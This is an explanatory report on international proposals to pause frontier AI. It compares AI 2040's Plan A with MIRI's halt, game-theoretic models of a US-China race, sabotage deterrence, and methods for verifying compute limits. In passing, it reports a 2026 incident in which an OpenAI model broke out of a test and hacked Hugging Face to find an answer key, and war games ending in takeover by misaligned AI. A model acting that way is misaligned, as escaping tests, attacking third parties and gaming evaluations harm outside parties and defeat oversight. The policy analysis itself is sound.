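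### A ten-year pause or an open-ended halt

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a decade, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | Potentially decades |
| New models | Allowed up to the level of top human experts | None above 10^24 FLOP |
| AI chips | Output grows, but rivals can destroy new capacity | Monitored, with no faster designs |
| Research on methods | Published and slowed | Much of it banned |
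| What the United States keeps | Its lead in compute, but not in methods | Its existing models and compute |
| What China keeps | Its AI companies, with access to American methods | Its existing models, with a veto over American training |

A government that wants AI's benefits would find Plan A easier to accept. Both countries would get better models every year until the mid-2030s, and their chipmakers would keep growing. Kokotajlo thinks AI at the level of human experts is weak enough to control and strong enough to transform the economy. But Plan A is also more dangerous, and he cites roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the world follows it. He worries most that regulators will approve something they should have stopped, and he says anyone who is really afraid of this should prefer a shutdown.

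The main argument for ending the pause is that the agreement might not last. Alexander points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. A longer pause would also give a secret project more time, and the compute it needs would keep shrinking. Alexander concludes that the two governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

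One commenter in the launch discussion proposed strengthening a longer halt by destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. Restarting the race might then take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement. MIRI rejected a similar plan, but Kokotajlo thought this one might be as good as Plan A or better. He worried, though, about what a secret project with 100,000 chips could do in a world that had given up its compute. The commenter answered that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories would be unlikely to run such a project, and that its chips would probably wear out in about five years.

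The AI Futures Project has also played about 100 war games on how governments might respond to advanced AI. The about ten games that began with the two countries already interested in a deal like Plan A went much better on average. In roughly two games that ended badly, governments restricted compute without opening up research and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. This is weak evidence for Plan A over a plain halt, because there were few such games and the person playing the AI often decided whether it was aligned. The games do illustrate how a change of president could end either kind of pause.

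Kokotajlo says he might switch to advocating a shutdown if he became convinced that international agreements could be stable for decades. His disagreement with MIRI is therefore largely about politics. MIRI's drafters think a halt could last if leaders understood the danger, while he doubts governments would keep one going long enough.

### Whether China could sign in order to slow America

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China could sign the deal, keep a secret project running and benefit from the slowdown in America even if the project failed. AI 2040 estimates that such a project would have less than a 10 percent chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. The reader replied that slowing America could be a goal in itself.

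AI 2040's strongest argument is that a secret project would be too slow to win. It describes a hypothetical project under a Chinese hydroelectric power station, running on smuggled chips with a capacity of about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is six times the size of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, but the scenario has some 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research and development. The secret project would have about one two-hundredth of that research compute and, by Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, would move about 12 times more slowly than the open projects. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar estimate from the AI 2040 team.

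The gap would be smaller if the secret project could copy what the open ones published, which is one reason AI 2040 favors progress that comes more from chips than from methods. The open projects would also keep advancing under Plan A, and governments could adjust the pace to keep them ahead. Kokotajlo adds that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's largest companies could do it in a few months, and the current race would be even more dangerous than he thinks.

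China would, however, slow America simply by signing. The same ceiling would bind China's own companies, and American inspectors would monitor nearly all its chips, but China would also be catching up. Alexander lists the enforced tie among Beijing's reasons to agree, so the proposal relies on the motive that the reader finds suspicious. Whether this makes the deal a bad one for Washington depends on what it could have done with its lead. The same reader suggested describing Plan A more bluntly, as the United States giving up some of its lead for several years of alignment research while expecting China to cheat a little and eventually leave.

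As described, the pause is weakest at the point where a country leaves it. Destroying the new data centres would restore the old balance in hardware, but China would keep every American method published in the meantime. The United States would resume the race with more compute than China but few other advantages.

Smuggling could also make China appear to be cheating when it was not. If Beijing did not know where all its smuggled chips were, it could not prove that it had declared them, and Washington might assume that they were in a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore wants the United States either to enforce its export controls properly or to repeal them. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that lie detection could help later in the scenario, when it starts to work well on people and an official who refused a test would need an excuse, but negotiators in 2029 could not count on it.

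### The odds and the reception

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kevin Frazier, who conducted the Lawfare interview, said their estimate had risen from 15 to 18 percent after an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face to look for an answer key. Their estimate for the default of racing at full speed fell from 30 to 20 percent.

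Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe their position will improve with time. He expects them to refuse a deal as long as both remain true. They might change their minds after more incidents, or once they realise that American compute will keep them behind. He thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. He argues to Americans who don't fear losing control of AI that a race could also start a world war or let a president or chief executive use superintelligence to become a dictator.

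Alexander is the plan's best-known supporter, but he is not neutral because it includes some of his writing. He had been close to despair about AI, and he likes that Plan A offers accelerationists faster growth than they expect while giving safety researchers time. Frazier praised the authors for working through the consequences of their proposal and said he would assign it to his students. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the plan deserved serious study, but he predicted that most people would reduce it to a few sentences about slowing down, a deal with China and monitoring compute.

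Hostile readers most often attacked the monitoring, which several called an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. Alexander responded in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, recalling a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley treat ordinary regulation as if only a world dictatorship could enforce it. Plan A would leave customers' conversations as private as they are now. The critics have more of a point about AI researchers, whose work would be public and subject to their government's approval.

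Others doubted that the plan was politically realistic. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought the scenario was too strange to persuade politicians because they neither know nor care about ideas such as acausal trade, a topic in decision theory. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government convinced of the danger would simply take over the AI companies. A takeover would undercut the plan's aim of spreading power among many private developers, and it is not one of the plan's five options.

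Kokotajlo has changed his mind most about whether American regulation or a deal with China should come first. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued that the scenario reinforces the idea of a race by making regulation wait for the deal. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, because Beijing would take the offer more seriously from a government that had already made some of the sacrifices. As a first step, he suggests that leading companies use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, up from perhaps half now, and the other 20 percent for research and training. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25 to 50 percent. China might catch up a little, but he expects it to slow down too, because so much of its progress comes from copying American work.

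## Whether racing serves either country's interest

Critics of a halt expect China to use any American slowdown to overtake the United States, and they doubt that a treaty would prevent this. Game theorists and economists have tried to work out when the critics would be right.

### The case for racing

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank in Washington, argues in *Stop the AI Pause* that even a temporary limit would create more strategic problems than it solved for democracies facing authoritarian competitors such as China. In October 2025, AEI's James Pethokoukis pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. He wrote that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an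 AI Race?*, 2026). But Alibaba would spread its investment over three years, whereas Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

Few advocates want one country to stop alone. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes even a ban on new data centres in the United States and calls for an international regime instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group PauseAI, whose main demand is a treaty that China would also sign.

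The race objection still applies to a treaty. Suppose superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including the power to disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. The United States could then win by breaking the treaty if China kept it, and would have to race to avoid defeat if China broke it. China would reason the same way, so the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race even if both would prefer that neither did.

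Several influential Americans have accepted the premise that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that countries with superintelligence would have complete dominance over those without it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first.

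Other critics dispute the danger rather than the treaty's logic. Castro (2025), in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, argues that calls for a ban rest on speculation and that today's systems are tools, not autonomous threats. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, attributes such calls to a dislike of the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. AEI's writers differ on whether slowing down must mean losing the race. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, would tie any American slowdown to matching Chinese restraint.

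### The reply that everyone would lose

Advocates answer that nobody can win this race. MIRI thinks that if any country builds superintelligence soon with anything like current methods, the most likely outcome is human extinction. The winner's own people would die too, so a government that understood the risk would have no reason to go first. Mark Beall made a similar point to a House committee in June 2025, when he distinguished the familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage from a separate race towards superintelligence that sets humanity against time and its own creation (Beall, 2025).

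*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments that expected superintelligence to kill them would sign a treaty and help enforce it. It compares them to North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them because its leaders don't want to die in a nuclear war. It adds that a leader who disagreed about the danger would still face a coalition of great powers that would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives and might respond with force.

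The supplement concedes that a government might be reckless enough to try building superintelligence if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. *If Anyone Builds It* attributes this to misunderstanding, because it considers the real odds far worse. But experts disagree about those odds, and a leader could know the debate and still accept the 5 percent figure.

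A government could also race while taking extinction seriously. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States stops, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. It would therefore accept the 10 percent risk. The shared-extinction reply works against this reasoning only if leaders think the danger is high or a treaty makes the rival much less likely to continue.

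### A worked example

The following game uses invented payoffs for illustration. Two governments each choose to race or pause. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a shared pause is worth 0.5 to each. Each country that races adds a separate 15 percent risk of a catastrophe, which is worth −C to each country. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. If both race and no catastrophe occurs, each has an even chance of winning.

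The table gives the average payoff to the government choosing between the rows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.36 − 0.28C |

A government that races alone has an 85 percent chance of winning and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 72 percent (0.85 × 0.85), so each has a 36 percent chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe is 28 percent.

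If C is below about 2.33, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, and if C is above about 2.83, each does better by pausing. Between those values, each does better by matching the other, so there are two stable outcomes: both governments race or both pause.

The thresholds depend heavily on the risk.

| Risk from each racer | Racing is always better if C is below | Pausing is always better if C is above |
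|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 49.5 |
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 15% | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 1.17 |

A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent would race unless it thought a catastrophe would be at least 49 times as bad as victory would be good. Much of the dispute between AEI and MIRI is therefore about how large the risk is. Both governments would have to be persuaded that it is high. If both thought a catastrophe would be 10 times as bad as victory would be good, a government that put the risk at 15 percent would pause whatever its rival did, but a rival that put it at 1 percent would race.

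If each government thinks defeat is as bad as a catastrophe, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, racing is always the better response to a rival that races, however large C is. A shared pause can still be stable, but only if the governments trust each other. Even if C were enormous, each would have to be at least 71 percent sure that the other would pause.

### Restraint as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race objection also make racing dangerous. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and describe three dangers that follow.

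War is the first danger in the sequence. A nuclear-armed country that expected its rival to gain complete dominance would have reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project finished. It would hold back only if it didn't understand what was happening, the project was secret, or it thought it could win the race itself. A project needing huge data centres would be hard to hide, and if the threatened country thought it could win, the race would leave little time for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game of such a race in which countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

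A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. Gaining an advantage over every other military and AI system would probably require very fast progress, perhaps through AI that improves itself. Methods for controlling weaker systems might then stop working before anyone had developed replacements. If developers did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so an American victory could end American democracy, which the victory was meant to protect.

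On this view, each government would rather stop than race, as long as it expects the other to stop. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one government races, it gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still suffice.

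This conclusion depends heavily on the chosen numbers. A betrayed government ends up only one point worse off than in a mutual race, although the argument for racing assumes that second place means subjugation. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race would probably end in war or loss of control, so being betrayed would be little worse than racing. A government that thought it could survive the race would want much stronger assurances.

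In a 2025 paper against racing to AGI, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead question whether the winner would gain such an advantage. Other writers share this doubt. Lawfare points out that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon, and that rivals have historically copied new weapons quickly. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what a country would do after reaching AGI a year or two before its rival. Unless it used that time to stop the rival, the rival would soon have AGI too.

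If the winner would gain less, the case for racing is weaker, but so is Katzke and Futerman's case against it, because a rival with less to lose has less reason to start a war. The race would then be something like ordinary technological competition, which they don't expect a treaty to stop. They think controls on AI in general would probably fail because military and civilian systems are hard to tell apart, and they recommend an agreement aimed only at superintelligence projects. MIRI's cap would restrict much more ordinary AI development than that, so Katzke and Futerman's argument only partly supports it.

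### How a lead changes the incentives

In the worked example, the two countries are equals. Roussel and colleagues instead model a leader and a follower. They vary the winner's advantage from nothing to everything, and also vary how likely the stronger country is to win. As in the worked example, they assume racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and measure its harm on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. They describe four "strategic worlds".

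| World | Stable outcome | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both think a catastrophe would be extremely costly |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it were confident that the other would |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of losing outweighs fear of catastrophe, especially when the two are close |

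In their equations, both countries race when C is below about 1.6, are in the Trust world when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause when it is above 8.9. These thresholds assume that the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and small advantages usually decide the race. If the winner takes only 70 percent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

When one country has a clear lead, the follower is harder to persuade. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning and C is 2, then by the same equations the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. China would be the follower today, so on this account it would need a greater fear of catastrophe or some other reason to stop. Kokotajlo instead expects the United States to be less willing to make a deal because it is ahead.

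The difference comes partly from what Roussel and colleagues mean by a pause. In their model, if both countries pause, one still wins by reaching superintelligence safely. The leader can pause and keep most of its chance of winning. Under MIRI's halt, nobody would reach superintelligence for decades, so the model is a better guide to whether countries would proceed carefully than to whether they would stop.

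The 15 percent figure is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, who typically put the chance of human extinction nearer 5 percent and the chance of a wider range of bad outcomes higher. They concede that there seems to be limited room for a moratorium now, but argue that leaders increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley summit and the creation of national safety institutes. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which makes the trend look less steady than they suggest.

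Dung is one of the paper's seven authors. Two others, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. The paper discusses the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, and members of the institute commented on drafts. These ties could have influenced the level of risk the authors chose and which political events they counted as evidence, but they don't affect the algebra, which anyone can check.

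### How long both sides would keep a pause

A government might have good reason to start a pause and later lose its reason to continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models how this could happen. The model begins with a leader that stops while a rival six months behind keeps going. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying supplies 81 percent of its progress at first, but closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap shrinks. The follower therefore needs 12 months, not six, to catch up.

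If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. For a given lead, a follower that copies more takes longer to catch up because it does less research of its own.

The leader could pause alone for about a year before losing its lead. The two countries could pause together for longer, but either might secretly restart. In Gan's main example, the world's stock of compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret project that starts later has more chips, so the follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it started one year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started two years in. The visible gap between the countries would not have changed, but the leader would have less time to detect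 the project and respond.

Gan then gives each outcome a value. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, a successful secret breakout 3.2, and waiting while the other side breaks out 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. A government considering cheating therefore chooses between a certain 2.5 and a gamble that yields either 3.2 or 1.0. It has no incentive to cheat if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 percent.

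As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent, so monitoring costs each country more. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference in payoff between cooperating and racing. At the cost Gan assumes, the countries can afford enough monitoring as long as catching up would take at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9.

| Version of the example | Last month in which both would keep cooperating |
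|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the game stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The treaty also verifies equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |

In the cheaper version, cooperation doesn't collapse at month 31.8, because Gan's pause is scheduled to end at month 36 and a country that cheated that late would not have time to catch up before everyone restarted. In the expensive version, deterrence would require a catch-up time of nearly 14 months, but from the start the follower needs only 12, which is too short to deter cheating.

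The pause at the end of Plan A would last five years (60 months). Gan's main example covers less than a third of that, and the cheaper version covers a little over half. Gan does not extend the main example to five years, but the same equations give a catch-up time of about one month by the end. Monitoring would then have to cost roughly a sixth of what Gan assumes. The comparison is rough because Gan pauses AI when it can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A would wait until AI matched top human experts.

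These dates depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, chooses the value of each outcome and the cost of monitoring, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Gan also holds the leader's ability to break out constant in the main example. If it grew with compute, cooperation could end at month 12.4. Under the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of catastrophe, a race would be so dangerous for the first six months that the leader would not restart even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. Cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

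The advantage of breaking out of a halt is also uncertain. In Gan's example, even if the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader, the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced AI first. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower can exploit it before the leader catches up.

The shrinking catch-up time is a stronger result than any particular date, because it appears in nearly every version of the model that Gan tries. But it depends on compute continuing to grow. In this model, if governments froze the total stock of chips, the catch-up time would stop shrinking. That favours MIRI's controls on chip production and Davidson's proposal to ban new data centres over Plan A, which lets the supply of chips grow. To offset this, Plan A would make the new chips easy for a rival to disable,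 but Gan does not model that.

Gan also estimates that the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A two-year shared pause with continued safety research would cut it to 7 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, but only to 79 percent if the other country's project also runs to completion. By these estimates, a pause that ended in another unregulated race might achieve very little.

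### What the models leave out

All these models treat a country as a single actor with stable preferences. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A president who wanted to stop the second would also have to stop the first. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Hass (2026) notes that private investment drives American AI while state planning drives China's, and that talk of a single race oversimplifies what each country wants. If Beijing cares more about factories than about superintelligence, it might give up superintelligence readily but resist limits on ordinary AI.

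Roussel and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. An American party trying to keep the presidency may make short-term choices that are bad for the country, and each government may have its own beliefs about the danger. The countries in their model also choose only once, whereas real governments could watch each other and adjust. That could make cooperation easier, since a country that cheats today loses the benefits of later agreements. More participants would probably make cooperation harder.

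The models also leave out most of the risk that inspection poses to national security. Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes, but an inspector who checks a data centre might also learn military secrets. A government might refuse a treaty for that reason even if it could easily afford the inspectors.

At most, the models support the claim that racing isn't always the rational choice and that leaders who greatly feared a catastrophe could have selfish reasons to stop. But a mutual race remains a stable outcome in Katzke and Futerman's game and in Gan's, even where both countries would be better off pausing. They would still need a way to move from racing to pausing.

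### Deterrence by sabotage

Under the main rival proposal, each government would threaten to sabotage the other's AI project if it made a bid for dominance, and neither would have to sign a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed this in a 2025 paper, Superintelligence Strategy. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and end with bombing the data centres.

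Deterrence doesn't depend on a shared fear of extinction. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, imminent superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not building it. A leader who trusted engineers to control the technology would still have reason to stop a rival from getting it first. Deterrence also requires no Senate vote or Chinese ratification, and each country could prepare for it alone.

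Sabotage may also be a more believable threat than restarting the race. In the most dangerous version of Gan's model, a leader would not respond to cheating by racing, because that would make catastrophe more likely. Destroying the cheating country's data centre would reduce that risk but add a risk of war. A threat of sabotage is least believable against a nuclear power that might retaliate, as both the United States and China might.

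The sabotage would also have to come at the right time. Dangerous training is hard to recognise, so a government might act too late if it waited for clear evidence, or could start a war over a commercial model if it acted on suspicion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments build data centres away from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate. But if two rivals agreed on which projects justified an attack, they would already have negotiated part of a treaty.

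Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that technical advances could make deterrence temporary, for example if developers learned to spread training over many small sites. Sabotage might only delay a determined country, which could rebuild somewhere better protected. Meanwhile, both countries could keep improving their AI until one of them felt threatened enough to attack.

The blueprints combine an agreement with the threat of attack. MIRI's draft permits attacks on illegal projects as a last resort, and Plan A would put new data centres within a rival's reach. Each agreement defines violations, and inspections give governments better evidence than spies alone could. Without a treaty, a government relying on sabotage would need to know just as much about its rival's projects, but the rival would have no obligation to allow inspections.

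## Whether each side could check the other

To check that a rival was observing a halt, a government would need to know where the rival's AI chips were, what they were doing, and whether its researchers were still working on forbidden methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judged that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for MIRI, found that the vast majority of methods needed years of research before they could be used.

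Scher and Thiergart add that access can often replace technology, since a government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres has less need for sophisticated sensors. The methods ready today therefore tend to expose the most to a rival, while most of those that would protect secrets are still in development.

### Supply-chain records

New AI chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The supply chain depends on TSMC, three makers of fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, governments could halt production there. A rival could learn from supply-chain records how many chips a country was acquiring,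 but not how it used them.

The records are less helpful for chips already in use. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its search for data centres located only 15 percent of the chips. That search covered large facilities and relied on public sources, so governments could locate more by demanding companies' own records.

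### Chip declarations

MIRI's draft requires each government to provide a register of its chips. The register would prove little by itself, but the other side could test it. If a spy or a satellite found a data centre missing from the list, the omission would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the chips inside were doing. Governments could exchange lists without new technology, but each would be giving a rival a map of its most valuable computing sites, which would be useful in a war.

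Several methods could confirm that a declared chip is where its owner says it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as somewhat less established and less invasive. A newer method measures how quickly a chip responds to messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The method gives only a rough location, and Scher and Thiergart warn that chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on it.

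### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can look for undeclared data centres without permission from the country below. Large sites stand out because of their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a detection program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s may have the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel.

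Electricity records could narrow the search for data centres, which draw power steadily day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so the records can only suggest where to look. A foreign government would also need the local utilities to cooperate, and it would learn a good deal about the country's industry from the records.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was hiding them, but that smaller sites are much harder to find. If a government was hiding its sites, searchers could not confidently rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

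### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could start work as soon as governments admitted them, counting the chips, installing cameras and checking that no hardware left the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. To make monitoring more continuous, MIRI's draft would give inspectors ongoing access to the chips, at least until automated checks are good enough to replace some of their visits.

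Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. If inspectors couldn't find out, they could ask the owner to switch the chips off, which is much easier to confirm. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, but it would end existing AI services that both governments want to keep.

Inspectors might also learn military secrets, a problem that Cold War negotiators faced too. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that they could later open the centres to inspectors with less fear.

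### Telling training from use

Most blueprints would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training new ones. In large-scale training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall in a recognisable rhythm. Power use is less regular when models are answering requests from many users.

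Scher and Thiergart expected these patterns to be hard to tell apart if the operator was a hostile state. Recent experiments are more encouraging, but they are small. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before.

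Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip doing permitted work and then looked for departures from that recording. The method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. But it depends on a complete and honest recording, and Kimpson tested it on only one chip running very small models.

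A treaty would more likely rely on a meter outside the data centre, where the signal is weaker. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. With a full day of readings, at least 87 percent of the best-disguised runs were detected. The meter would show a rival only the site's electricity use, not its code or data.

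False alarms would be a practical problem. The five-minute test gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, so inspectors who checked a compliant site every five minutes would get nearly three false alarms a day. The day-long test gives a false alarm one time in 1,000. Nobody has yet reported a similar trial at a real data centre, where other equipment with a regular cycle could also set off the meter.

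Governments could also require "compute accounting". The owner would log everything its chips did, and inspectors would re-run a sample of that work to check the log. The owner would have to show that any chip time left unaccounted for was too short for a forbidden training run. At a large site, the accounting would have little room for error. If 100,000 H100s each perform 10^15 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 0.4 percent of their time in a month.

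Re-running the work could expose a company's models and code, so Harack and colleagues propose doing it in a neutral data centre that the two governments build and guard together. The owner's data centre would produce digital fingerprints of the code and data it used. Later, the owner would send the originals to the neutral site, where matching fingerprints would prove they were genuine. A program that both governments had approved would then check the originals against the treaty and report only the result.

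Some of the technology each side would need to check the other already works. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected shared code and ran it on one another's private data without revealing the data. The trial relied on security features built into recent Nvidia chips. Harack thinks such features are probably good enough to protect commercial models, but would not trust them to keep the United States or China from obtaining state secrets.

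Better security features inside the chips would take years to design and spread, and each government would have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices attached to the network, which engineers might build and install in as little as several months of focused work. The two countries could make them together in older, less sensitive factories.

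Scher and Thiergart particularly favor a simple version that limits how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips (128, for example). The connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for many groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need to inspect the equipment but not the code.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Governments could also learn about violations from the people who do the work, through whistleblower programmes and interviews. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. They are unsure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart are more confident that whistleblowers and interviews would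 be effective. This is hard to settle from past cases, because nobody can count the secret projects that were never discovered.

Paying and protecting whistleblowers would help expose violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families. A narrow reporting channel need not reveal much beyond the violation, but each government might fear that the other would use it to recruit spies.

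Interviews are similarly easy to start. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a researcher hiding something on that government's orders would then be unlikely to admit it. Lie detectors wouldn't solve this, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

### Verifying a ban on research

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on training, because research can need very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. A cluster and an experiment of that size would both fall below the limits at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every such cluster in the world.

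Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are probably the most useful for finding secret projects. The agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Inspectors could also search offices and computers, since researchers usually keep notes and experiment logs. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse, but no member has ever used that right.

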